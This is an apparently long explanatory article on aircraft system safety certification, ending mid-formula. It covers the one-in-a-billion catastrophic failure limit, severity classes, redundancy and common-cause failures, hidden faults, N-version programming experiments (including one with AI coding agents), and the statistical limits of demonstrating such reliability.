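Boeing's figures show that between 2006–2015 and 2016–2025, departures rose by 22% and the fatal accident rate fell by 60%. Together, these changes imply about half as many fatal accidents (1.22 × 0.4 ≈ 0.49), which matches the recorded fall. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, also counts turboprops and finds a slower improvement. Its rate fell by about 38%, from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. Annual totals are still small enough to vary considerably by chance. IATA counts eight fatal accidents in 2025, against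 a five-year average of six.

The 80% goal was harder to reach. The commission put the US rate at 0.3 fatal accidents per million departures. Boeing reports the same rate for North America, Central America and the Caribbean together in 1996–2005, and a rate 70% lower, 0.09, in 2016–2025. This isn't a strict test of the goal, because the region is wider than the United States.

Nobody tightened the 10⁻⁹ limit to achieve this. TIME reported that Boeing had attributed 73% of fatal accidents to flight-crew error, which the limit doesn't cover. The commission called for better training, more attention to human factors and faster adoption of proven technology, as well as changes to certification. A regulator can therefore keep the number of accidents from rising without changing the limit on system failures, as long as most accidents have other causes that can be reduced.

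A regulator could also fix the number of failures directly, by setting each type's limit at an allowed number of events divided by its expected lifetime hours. The manufacturer would then need to predict how many aircraft it would sell. Max Kingsley-Jones of the aviation consultancy Cirium Ascend, quoted by Fortune, says that he never expected the A320 to become the most-delivered airliner and that Airbus probably didn't either. If every type had the same allowance, people flying on a type with a hundred aircraft could also face 75 times the risk per hour permitted on the illustrative fleet of 10,000 in the table. And a manufacturer could get a looser limit by dividing one large fleet into several types in name only, which would not reduce the total number of accidents.

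A fixed rate avoids these problems but makes no allowance for a type that sells far better than anyone planned. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, notes that no systematic process checks whether the assumptions in a safety assessment stay valid throughout a type's operating life. Engineers may reopen the assessment after an accident or incident. Vincent recommends that they keep checking it against the operating data that newer aircraft can supply cheaply, so that they could find a wrong assumption before it caused an accident.

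## Why worse failures must be rarer

The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour covers only catastrophic failure conditions. Most aircraft failures are much milder, and holding them all to that limit would cost a lot and save few lives. EASA's guidance on system failures, included in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, follows the general principle that the worse the effect of a failure condition, the lower its probability should be. Regulators apply this principle by sorting failure conditions into five classes.

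### The five classes

The definitions and limits in the table are from the FAA's circular.

| Class | Typical effect | Example | Upper limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | The passengers' entertainment system stops working | None |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, a little more work for the crew, some discomfort | The public address system fails | 10⁻³ |
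| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work for the crew, possibly injuries | The crew loses the warning that would report a system failure | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to be reliable, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the pilots | The aircraft runs off the runway at 45 knots (83 km/h) | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | The pilots lose all pitch control | 10⁻⁹ |

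Manufacturers don't have to do any calculations for minor failures, because the FAA considers that normal industry practice already meets the figure, which is given only for reference. Section 25.1309 requires major failure conditions to be "remote" and hazardous ones to be "extremely remote", and the circular puts numbers on these terms, as it does for catastrophic conditions. These limits are approximate too. A calculated value can be up to twice the limit for a major condition and three times the limit for a hazardous one.

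The FAA's regulation defines each term by how often the failure should occur in service. A remote failure won't happen to every aircraft of a type, but may happen several times across a number of them. An extremely remote one may happen "a few times" in the life of the whole type. The numbers fit these descriptions reasonably well for a small fleet. In an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, a minor failure condition at its limit would occur 75 times, and a major one at its limit would have about an even chance of occurring at all. A hazardous condition at its limit would be expected once in Lloyd and Tye's fleet of a hundred aircraft. In the previous section's illustrative fleet of 10,000, it would be expected 75 times, which is too often to fit the FAA's description of "a few times".

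The milder classes of failure got numerical limits first. According to the FAA's history, the Concorde standard gave numerical limits to every class except catastrophic, for which it limited only the combined total. The FAA's 1982 guidance had three categories, one of which, "essential", covered what are now the major and hazardous classes. The agency added a separate hazardous class only in 2024, to match the European rules.

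### How a failure condition gets its class

Engineers assign the classes in a functional hazard assessment, the review of functions that finds the failure conditions. They start it early in the design and update it as the design develops. For each way a function such as steering on the ground could fail, they work out the effects on the aircraft, its crew, its passengers and anyone nearby, and give each effect a class. The most severe effect determines the class of the failure condition.

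The severity of a failure depends on the circumstances as well as the failure itself. Smoke, bad weather or a long flight to the nearest airport can make the effect worse. A second system that does the same job can make it milder, and so can a crew able to recognize and handle the problem. Severity doesn't depend on whether the law requires the equipment. An autopilot, even if optional, may be able to cause a catastrophic failure condition, while the transponders that aircraft must carry to identify themselves to air traffic control may be able to cause only minor ones.

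Runway excursions show how many assumptions go into classifying a failure's severity. CATA's *Runway Excursion Hazard Classification* (2024) records how the American, European, Canadian and Brazilian regulators agreed to classify system failures, for example in the brakes or nosewheel steering, that make an aircraft leave the runway. Such a failure is at least major at speeds up to 30 knots (56 km/h), at least hazardous above 30 and up to 60 knots, and catastrophic above 60. To find the speed, engineers normally assume a dry runway at an altitude of 5,000 feet and a crosswind of at least 10 knots. They may also assume that no buildings or vehicles stand beside the runway, because they can't design for every airport. If the failure is catastrophic only in a stronger crosswind, they can combine the probability of that wind with the probability of the failure.

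The class also determines how much safety analysis a condition needs. For conditions with minor effects or none, engineers usually only review the design and installation to check that the failure can't spread to other systems. A major condition often needs only a reasoned argument or a good service record. Hazardous and catastrophic conditions usually need detailed numerical analysis. Only catastrophic conditions are subject to the rule that no single failure may cause them.

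### Is the hundredfold step proportionate?

The allowed failure rate falls by a factor of 100 with each step in severity, from minor to catastrophic. In its guidance, EASA explains where the catastrophic limit came from but not why the steps are that large. It says only that less severe failures "could be relatively more likely to occur".

One way to judge the steps is to compare the harm that each class allows:

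expected harm per hour = rate × average harm per event

If the harm also changes a hundredfold with each class, the two changes cancel and every failure condition at its limit has the same expected harm. If the harm rises by less, the limits on severe failures are stricter than equal expected harm requires. The table shows both cases. The casualty figures are illustrative averages, so 0.01 deaths per event means one death per hundred events.

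| Class | Limit per hour | Deaths per event, rising a hundredfold | Expected deaths per hour | Deaths per event, rising tenfold | Expected deaths per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 0.0001 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 10⁻⁷ | 10 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 100 | 10⁻⁷ | 100 | 10⁻⁷ |

If a failure that does ten times the harm may happen only a hundredth as often, the allowed rate is inversely proportional to the square of the harm. More generally, if each step multiplies the harm by *s* and divides the allowed rate by 100, the allowed rate is proportional to harm^(−*k*), where *k* = 2 ÷ log₁₀ *s*. *k* is 1 when *s* is 100, and greater than 1 for any smaller increase in harm.

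The hundredfold figures are more plausible for the milder classes. A failure that killed someone one time in ten would be too serious to call minor. Minor and major failures do most of their harm by making something worse more likely, so the figures can also be read as chances of losing the aircraft and everyone in it. With 100 people on board, an average of one death per hazardous failure could mean a 1% chance of such a loss. The chance would be one in 10,000 for a major failure and one in a million for a minor one. Each failure condition at its limit would then add 10⁻⁹ per hour to the probability of a crash, whatever its class. These chances are inferred from the limits, assuming they are proportionate, rather than measured.

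Whether the stricter limit on catastrophic failures offsets the extra deaths they cause, compared with hazardous failures, depends on the size of the aircraft. A hazardous failure that kills one person causes 10⁻⁷ expected deaths per hour at its limit. A catastrophic failure that kills two people causes 2 × 10⁻⁹ at its limit, a fiftieth as many, so the stricter limit more than offsets the extra death. The expected deaths are equal when the catastrophic failure kills 100 people. If it kills 300, it causes three times as many expected deaths as the hazardous failure, so the stricter limit only partly offsets the extra deaths.

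A regulator might want the limits to tighten faster than the number of deaths rises. Besides killing people, a crash can ground a fleet and frighten others away from flying. Hazardous failures also give engineers a chance to find a fault before it destroys an aircraft. But if the aim is only to prevent as many deaths as possible, stricter limits on the worst failures could divert effort that would save more people elsewhere.

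The limits apply to each failure condition separately, and classes can have different numbers of conditions. Even if the limits allowed equal harm per condition, they wouldn't necessarily allow equal harm per class. The British regulators assumed a number of conditions only for the catastrophic class, which they took to have a hundred. An aircraft with 1,000 major failure conditions, each at its limit, would have a major failure about every 100 flight hours.

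### Small differences that change the limit

The limit changes a hundredfold at each boundary between severity classes, although severity itself varies continuously. Suppose a steering fault sends an aircraft off the runway at 45 knots. According to CATA, an earlier FAA policy treated uncontrolled excursions at around 30 knots or more as catastrophic unless the manufacturer could justify another class. A catastrophic excursion had a limit of 10⁻⁹, and no single failure could be allowed to cause it. Under the 2024 agreement, the same event can be classed as hazardous, with a limit of 10⁻⁷ and no ban on single failures. Manufacturers had complained that the stricter approach could force unnecessary design changes, since system failures had caused few excursions. CATA still considers any excursion potentially catastrophic and tells engineers not to choose a class by speed alone.

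The number of deaths doesn't clearly separate hazardous failures from catastrophic ones either. A hazardous failure may kill "a relatively small number" of people and a catastrophic one kills two or more, so the definitions overlap. In 2022 the FAA proposed a note saying that a small number meant one, but dropped it after Boeing, Airbus and others objected that it was too restrictive. The FAA also rejected a request from Canada's regulator to count any death as catastrophic, partly because this would have departed from established practice and from EASA's definition. The FAA says manufacturers' judgments have varied with the size of the aircraft, the number of people on board and the size of the fleet, and it will continue to accept this. Fleet size can therefore affect which limit applies to a failure, but not the limits themselves.

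Assumptions about the crew can move a failure condition by more than one class. Engineers must check that the pilots will notice the problem and can deal with it in time, and consider what happens if they respond late or not at all. But once engineers judge the expected response to be reasonable, the analysis treats it as certain. Suppose a failure would destroy the aircraft unless the pilots intervened, and engineers class it as major because they expect the pilots to succeed. The failure is then allowed to occur at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If it occurs that often and pilots fail to save the aircraft one time in a hundred, it destroys aircraft at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the catastrophic limit. Meeting that limit would require pilots to fail no more than once in 10,000 times. Boeing relied on assumptions of this kind when it put the 737 MAX's flight-control software in too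 mild a class.

Mild failures can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose two independent minor failures, each with a probability of 10⁻³ per hour, would together be catastrophic. The chance of both on a one-hour flight is 10⁻⁶, a thousand times the limit of 10⁻⁹. For two major failures, each with a probability of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the chance is 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the limit. Multiplying the probabilities gives far too low a figure if one cause can produce both failures.

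The FAA therefore tells engineers to examine functions together as well as separately. Losing a warning alone is normally a major failure condition. But if the warning is for a failure that would be catastrophic when the crew didn't know about it, the combination of that failure and the lost warning must be extremely improbable.

### No class above one aircraft

Catastrophic is the most severe class, so the rule sets the same limit for a failure that kills 500 people on an airliner as for one that kills two on a business jet. If both occur at the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the airliner failure causes 250 times as many expected deaths per hour.

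The definitions also describe what happens to a single aircraft, so they have no class for a failure that destroys many aircraft at once. Such a failure could matter because aircraft of one type often run the same software, much as copies of an AI agent share the same parameters.

The average probability per flight hour can't make up for this, because it doesn't depend on when the losses happen. A fleet that flies 30 million hours a year and has one failure condition at exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour might lose one aircraft about every 33 years, or it might lose 100 aircraft on the same day to a shared fault about once every 3,300 years. Both give the same average, so both meet the numerical limit.

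The calculation in effect treats the loss of 100 aircraft together as 100 times as bad as the loss of one. A regulator who thought it more than 100 times as bad would need to add another class of failure, with a limit on how often such a shared event may happen. The present limit allows 10⁻¹¹ of these events per flight hour of the fleet, counting the loss of all 100 aircraft as one event, so the new limit would have to be lower than that.

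## How a design is calculated against the limit: redundancy, hidden faults and shared causes

After engineers class a failure condition as catastrophic, they calculate its probability from the failure rates of the parts that could cause it. Those parts fail far more often than once in a billion hours. R.G.W. Cherry & Associates' *Common Cause Failures* (2008), a course text on aircraft safety assessment, describes an airliner with three electrical generating channels, each of which failed about once in a thousand flights.

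Designers meet the limit through redundancy. They give a function two or more channels, each able to perform it alone, so the aircraft loses the function only if every channel fails. If the failures are independent, the probability that all the channels fail is the product of their separate failure probabilities, which can be extremely small. Most of the difficulty is in showing that the failures are independent and that no channel has already failed unnoticed.

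### What the average covers

The FAA's circular sets out the calculation in four steps:

1. Estimate the length of the average flight and of each phase, such as takeoff and cruise.
2. Calculate the chance of the failure condition on one such flight.
3. Average that chance over many flights, because a hidden fault can make an aircraft's later flights riskier than its earlier ones.
4. Divide by the length of the average flight in hours.

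Dividing by flight length puts short-range and long-range aircraft on the same scale. The result depends on whether a fault can occur at any time or only during one phase of the flight. MathPages compares a fault that can occur at any time, at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, with a takeoff fault that can occur only in the first 30 minutes, at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The takeoff fault therefore has a probability of 10⁻⁸ per flight, however long the flight lasts. The last column of the table applies the FAA's rule that engineers divide by one hour if a failure condition matters only in one phase.

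| Fault | Average flight | Probability per flight | Divided by flight length | Divided by one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any time | 10 hours | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ | Rule does not apply |
| Any time | 2 hours | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | Rule does not apply |
| Takeoff only | 10 hours | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Takeoff only | 2 hours | 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ |

On ten-hour flights, the two faults have the same average probability per flight hour. An aircraft that makes two-hour flights takes off five times as often in the same number of hours, so it has five times as many chances to suffer the takeoff fault. Over ten million flight hours, the probability of that fault is about 1% with ten-hour flights and about 5% with two-hour flights.

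Under the FAA's rule, the takeoff fault is ten times over the limit on both aircraft. MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B* objects that the division is meant to compare aircraft fairly, not to turn a probability into a rate, and that EASA's method has no such exception. That objection is correct if the aim is to limit accidents per hour flown. The FAA's rule instead limits the risk of each takeoff or landing, and is stricter for any flight longer than an hour.

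### Two channels and a shared cause

Engineers usually set out the calculation as a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the failure condition and works down to the failures of individual parts that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities when several parts must all fail to cause the condition, provided the failures are independent, and add them when any one failure would be enough.

Suppose an aircraft crashes if it loses both channels of a control system. Each channel works at the start of a one-hour flight and has a probability of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ of failing during it. That is one failure in about 31,600 hours, or three and a half years of continuous running. If the channels fail independently, the probability of losing both is (3.2 × 10⁻⁵)², or about 10⁻⁹, which just meets the limit.

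Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables the other channel too, such as a faulty batch of components. The shared failures alone have a probability of 0.01 × 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, or 3.2 × 10⁻⁷, about 320 times the limit. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. If *p* is the probability that one channel fails and *β* is the fraction of its failures that are shared, then:

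probability of losing both channels ≈ (1 − *β*)²*p*² + *βp*

The first term is the chance of two separate failures, and the second is the chance of one shared failure. The next table uses the same *p* throughout and assumes that a shared failure disables every channel.

| Shared fraction of failures (*β*) | Two channels | Three channels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.1% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
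| 1% | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10% | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

Adding a third channel makes the system more than 30,000 times safer if failures are fully independent, but makes almost no difference if 1% of channel failures are shared. Shared failures alone would exceed the limit if they made up more than one in 31,600 channel failures.

For the airliner with three generating channels, multiplying the channel failure rates predicts a total loss of generation on 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of flights. According to R.G.W. Cherry & Associates, the rate in service was several hundred times higher, mainly because of shared causes. Under the beta-factor model, a rate 300 times the prediction would result if only about one channel failure in 3,700 disabled all three channels.

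### Hidden faults

The two-channel calculation assumed that both channels worked at the start of the flight. If a backup can fail without anyone noticing, it may stay failed until the next inspection. The chance that it has failed rises from zero just after an inspection to about *λT* just before the next one, where *λ* is its failure rate and *T* is the number of hours between inspections. The average over the interval is about *λT*/2.

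MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements* shows that if two hidden faults have the same rate *λ* and the same inspection interval *T*, the average probability that both are present is (*λT*)²/3. Multiplying their separate averages would give only (*λT*)²/4. Both faults are most likely to be present late in the interval, so they tend to overlap even when neither causes the other.

The FAA works through an example of a failure condition with hidden causes. In the first combination, the hidden fault has a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and mechanics check for it every 1,000 hours, so the probability that it is present just before a check is 4 × 10⁻³. With the fault present, the aircraft is lost if another part fails, which has a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ on a flight of two and a half hours. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, which is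 less than half the limit.

The FAA nevertheless rejects this combination, because its 2024 rule allows at most a one in a thousand probability that the hidden fault is present, and here the probability is four in a thousand. Checking for the fault every 250 hours instead of every 1,000 would reduce the probability to one in a thousand.

The rule also requires that, once the hidden fault is present, the failures that could then cause a catastrophe have a combined probability of no more than about 10⁻⁵ per hour. Another combination in the FAA's example exceeds this limit. Its hidden fault has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being present, but the failure that would then destroy the aircraft has a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

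The probabilities of the seven combinations in the example add up to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. The failure condition as a whole therefore meets the numerical limit, although three of its combinations break one of the caps.

The caps apply when two failures together would be catastrophic and at least one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight. A manufacturer must first show that adding a monitor or another backup would be impractical. The combination must also meet the overall limit, because one exactly at both caps would have a probability of 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is ten times too high.

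The caps exist because a low average risk can conceal a few very dangerous flights. An aircraft flying with the hidden fault from the second rejected combination has a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 20,000 times the limit. The one-in-a-thousand cap limits how many flights leave with a backup already failed, and the 10⁻⁵ cap limits the risk on those flights.

The inspection interval matters as much as the failure rate. In an example from MathPages, a hidden fault that leaves an aircraft one failure away from catastrophe arises seven times in the life of a fleet. If mechanics find it after ten flights each time, the fleet makes 70 flights with the fault. If they find it after 10,000 flights, the fleet makes 70,000, which is a thousand times the exposure at the same failure rate.

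MathPages says the FAA's published formula handles hidden faults badly. According to the accompanying text, engineers should add up the probabilities for all the flights and divide by the number of flights, but the formula divides the probability for just one unspecified flight by that number. If engineers used the last flight before an inspection, they would get roughly the rate at which the fault arises, and the result would not reflect the effect of a long interval between inspections. MathPages, written by a contributor to the latest edition of the industry's safety assessment guide, suggests that manufacturers use the ordinary average in EASA's guidance instead, since the FAA's circular is not binding.

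### Keeping failures independent

Identical parts can fail together because they have the same manufacturing defect or wear out at the same age. R.G.W. Cherry & Associates give an example in which a component's failure rate rises from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour over 10,000 hours of use. The chance that two of them fail in the same hour then rises by a factor of 6.25, even though neither affects the other. One failure can also make others more likely, as when a generator fails and the remaining ones have to carry more load.

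People can make the same mistake in every channel. On one test flight, a system that pushes the nose down to recover from a stall activated just after takeoff because someone had misadjusted the switches in both of its channels. On another aircraft, the crew shut down every generating channel because a faulty meter, used for all of them, showed the wrong frequency.

Damage can also come from outside the system. In 1974, a cargo door came off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris. The sudden loss of pressure broke up the cabin floor and impaired the flight controls, and all 346 people on board died.

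The FAA expects designers to keep channels physically and electrically apart, and it describes three kinds of study to find what they have missed. A zonal safety analysis examines, area by area, how a leak or a loose part could affect nearby equipment. A particular risk analysis traces the effects of an outside event, such as a fire, a bird strike or a burst tire. A common mode analysis checks each set of failures that the fault tree treats as independent for a mistake in specification, design, manufacture, installation or maintenance that could cause them all.

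Using different kinds of equipment also helps. The BAe 146, a small British airliner, has a battery, two generators driven by its engines, one driven by an auxiliary power unit and one driven by hydraulic pressure. A defect in one kind of generator is unlikely to affect the rest. But different designs can add weight and cost or reduce performance, so designers often have to use identical equipment and rely on careful installation and inspection.

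These studies matter because the ban on catastrophic single failures also covers failures that a manufacturer can't show to be independent. A manufacturer therefore could not defend the two-channel design above by arguing that *β* was only 0.001%. The beta-factor model shows how much the result depends on independence, but the certification rules require engineers to remove shared causes, not just estimate how rare they are.

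### Why software has an assurance level

Software is the hardest shared cause to remove. Two channels running the same program have the same mistakes, so an input that makes one fail will make the other fail too. In the beta-factor model, *β* for such failures is 1, and the second channel provides no protection against them.

Software also doesn't have a failure rate in the way a pump does. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, point out that programs don't wear out or break. Any mistake is there from the beginning, and the program fails whenever an input triggers it. Because those inputs arrive unpredictably, the failures can look random, and in principle a program has some probability of failing in an hour of flight. But measuring a probability as low as 10⁻⁹ would take far more testing than anyone could do.

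The FAA therefore accepts evidence about how a manufacturer developed the software. This approach, called development assurance, is for systems too complex to test exhaustively. Engineers write down what the system must do, check that those requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the finished design meets them. The main software standard, DO-178, has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software whose failure would not affect safety. Levels closer to A require more thorough checks.

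A calculated 10⁻⁹ for a flight-control system covers failures of the computers but not mistakes in their programs. Nobody has established a conversion between a program's assurance level and a probability of failure, and Level A does not mean that a program fails less than once in a billion hours.

One way to regain the benefit of redundancy would be to have separate teams write a different program for each channel and let the majority decide the output. This is called N-version programming, where N is the number of programs. If the programs failed independently, a wrong majority would be far less likely than the failure of a single program. In an example from Butler and Finelli, three programs run once a second, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any run. The chance that at least two fail together within an hour is then about 10⁻⁸. Without the assumption of independence,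 it could be anything from zero to about 1%.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of that assumption. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each student's program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that the testing would not remove the same mistakes from all of them.

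The researchers then ran every program on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. Six of the programs being tested never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The difference is too large for chance to be a plausible explanation.

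About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the computer's limited precision. Others forgot one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. The shared faults occurred across both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several of them.

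Voting among three programs still reduced failures by a factor of about 18. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, written around 1990, Knight and Leveson report that single programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs and groups of three on 0.004%. Based on the recorded failure rates, the reduction would have been by a factor of more than 600 if the failures had been independent. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the failure rate of a three-program system by a factor of more than 30.

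The reply answered several years of criticism from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and his former students. They said the experiment measured a "casual programming process" and that a more disciplined one would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment, with six programs in six languages, they removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

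Knight and Leveson replied that this was the wrong comparison, because two programs can fail on the same input through different faults. They found no published test of independence in the UCLA work. They also argued that its 64-page specification prescribed so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ.

The best evidence on the dispute came from a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities. The programmers had followed a process much like UCLA's, and one of the critics was in the research group. Failures were not independent in this experiment either, which weakens the claim that better discipline would have changed the result. However, all these programs were small and written by students.

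Knight and Leveson concluded that their programs had not failed independently and that nobody should rely on N-version programming for extremely high reliability, but they did not conclude that the method was useless. Some designs depend on the method less. On the Airbus A310, two different programs control the wing's slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ for too long. The crew can then land safely using backup procedures, so the programs only have to avoid producing the same wrong output at the same time.

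In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Agents from five vendors wrote 69 programs from the original specification, 23 in each of three programming languages, and 48 passed the acceptance test. Shape of Code compares the number of inputs on which at least two programs failed with the number expected if the programs failed independently: 426 against 6 in Pascal, 424 against 57 in Python and 424 against 6 in Rust. The agents' programs failed less often than the students' had, but in Pascal and Rust their shared failures were about 70 times the expected number, compared with 10 times for the students.

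## Whether one in a billion can be shown to be met

Safety assessments reach 10⁻⁹ by multiplying the failure rates of separate parts. Running the whole system and counting its failures would be a more direct check, but a failure this rare would take far longer to observe than any test program lasts, and usually longer than a fleet's total flying time. Engineers, regulators and academic critics largely agree on this but disagree about what should replace the missing evidence.

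### Three billion hours without a failure

Suppose a system runs for *T* hours without failing. If its true failure rate is *r*, the chance of this is e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. A rate above 3/*T* would therefore have produced at least one failure with more than 95% probability. The test alone supports, with 95% confidence, a rate no higher than 3/*T*, but it doesn't support a lower limit. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives this rule for software that runs continuously. Supporting a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour therefore takes about three billion failure-free hours for 95% confidence, or 4.6 billion for 99%.

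The table applies this bound to a single failure condition that has never occurred. The A320 figures are the estimates made earlier.

| Experience without the failure | Hours | Lowest rate supported at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| One unit running for a year | 8,766 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| All large jets in 2025 | 7.8 × 10⁷ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| A320 family to date | 4 × 10⁸ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| A320s delivered and on order, whole working life | 1.25 × 10⁹ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
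| Needed for the limit | 3 × 10⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |

Even the most-delivered airliner family in history will probably retire before it has flown enough hours to show that one failure condition meets the limit. The world fleet would need 38 years without the failure, at its 2025 level of flying, to show this. If the failure occurred once in that time, the flying needed would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

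The combined rate of all system failures is much easier to check. Large jets flew roughly 650 million hours from 2016 to 2025. If system failures caused seven fatal accidents in that time, the higher of the counts given earlier, the 95% upper bound on their rate is about 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That is a fifth of the 10⁻⁷ that British regulators allowed for all catastrophic system failures. This is good evidence that the airliners of that decade met the combined limit as a group, but it was available only after they had flown, and it can't show that a new type or any particular failure condition meets its limit.

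The bound also depends on conditions that are hard to meet in practice. Ladkin and Littlewood require future inputs to have exactly the same distribution as the recorded ones, and every failure during the recorded operation to have been noticed. They describe a developer who assured assessors that a program didn't depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. No number of failure-free hours with good reception would have revealed the dependence.

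### Testing before the first flight

Manufacturers need evidence before passengers board, so they would have to run the hours on test equipment. In 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated how long that would take for a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is ten times stricter than the aviation limit. One unit would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing, and 10,000 units running together would average 114 years before the first failure. Butler and Finelli thought test budgets would rarely cover more than ten units. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets the aviation limit, 10,000 units would have to run for 34 years without a failure.

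Developers usually fix the faults that testing finds, so the program improves during testing. A reliability growth model uses the record of past failures and fixes to predict the corrected program's failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. On their fitted trend, each fix cuts the failure rate to about a quarter of what it was.

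A system that handles ten inputs a second must fail on fewer than about 3 in 10¹⁵ of them to meet the ten-hour target. On the fitted trend, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach that rate. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years because the remaining faults would be so rare. Across the six programs in the data, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the trend continued that far.

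*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same diminishing returns in tests of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, because frequent faults show up first. The paper also cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. That is about 2 × 10⁻⁸ errors per hour, so one such fault, if catastrophic, would exceed the aviation limit more than twentyfold.

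Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly. A system that handles few inputs in a mission can have a higher chance of failure on each and still meet the limit. If a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time for the ten-hour target falls from 1.14 million years at ten inputs a second to 32 years at one an hour, and 16 days at one a month. But flight controls handle ten inputs a second or more, and designers can't slow them down to make testing easier. Slower systems also tend to do more work on each input, and someone still has to check whether each answer was right.

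### What prior evidence adds

People judging a new flight-control program consider its developers' record, how careful their process was, and how closely the design resembles an older one, as well as test results. Littlewood and Strigini asked how much this other evidence could add. They used Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and updates it as results come in.

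They started with an observer who knows nothing about the program's failure rate. After *T* failure-free hours, this observer gives the program an even chance of running another *T* hours without failing. To expect a median of a billion hours before the first failure, the observer has to see the program run for a billion hours without failing. Prior knowledge can shorten the test, but it has to be very strong. In their example, someone who wants a median of a million hours and will test for only a thousand must essentially believe the median is a million hours before the test begins.

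A good development process could justify some of that belief. Suppose a method has produced *n* programs and all of them met their reliability targets. For an observer who knew nothing about the method beforehand, the chance that the next program will meet its target is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next program falls short. The formula is optimistic because it assumes that the projects were alike and that the earlier programs were known to have met their targets. When Littlewood and Strigini combined a good process with a long failure-free test, confidence improved, but not dramatically.

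A mathematical proof can cover all of a program's inputs at once, without sampling. It can show that the program matches its specification, but not that the specification describes the real aircraft and the air around it. This limit worried Littlewood and Strigini more than the possibility of mistakes in the reasoning. Computers can now check every step of a proof, which deals with the mistakes but not with the limit.

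Later researchers found a better use for prior evidence. Ladkin and Littlewood point to work from 2013 that combines operating history with evidence that a program has no faults at all. This approach belongs to a family of methods called conservative Bayesian inference, which use only the prior beliefs that engineers can defend and assume the worst about everything else. Let *p* be the engineers' confidence, before any operation, that the program contains no fault able to cause the failure. If it does contain one, let the failure rate be *r*. After *T* failure-free hours, the chance of a failure in the next *t* hours is:

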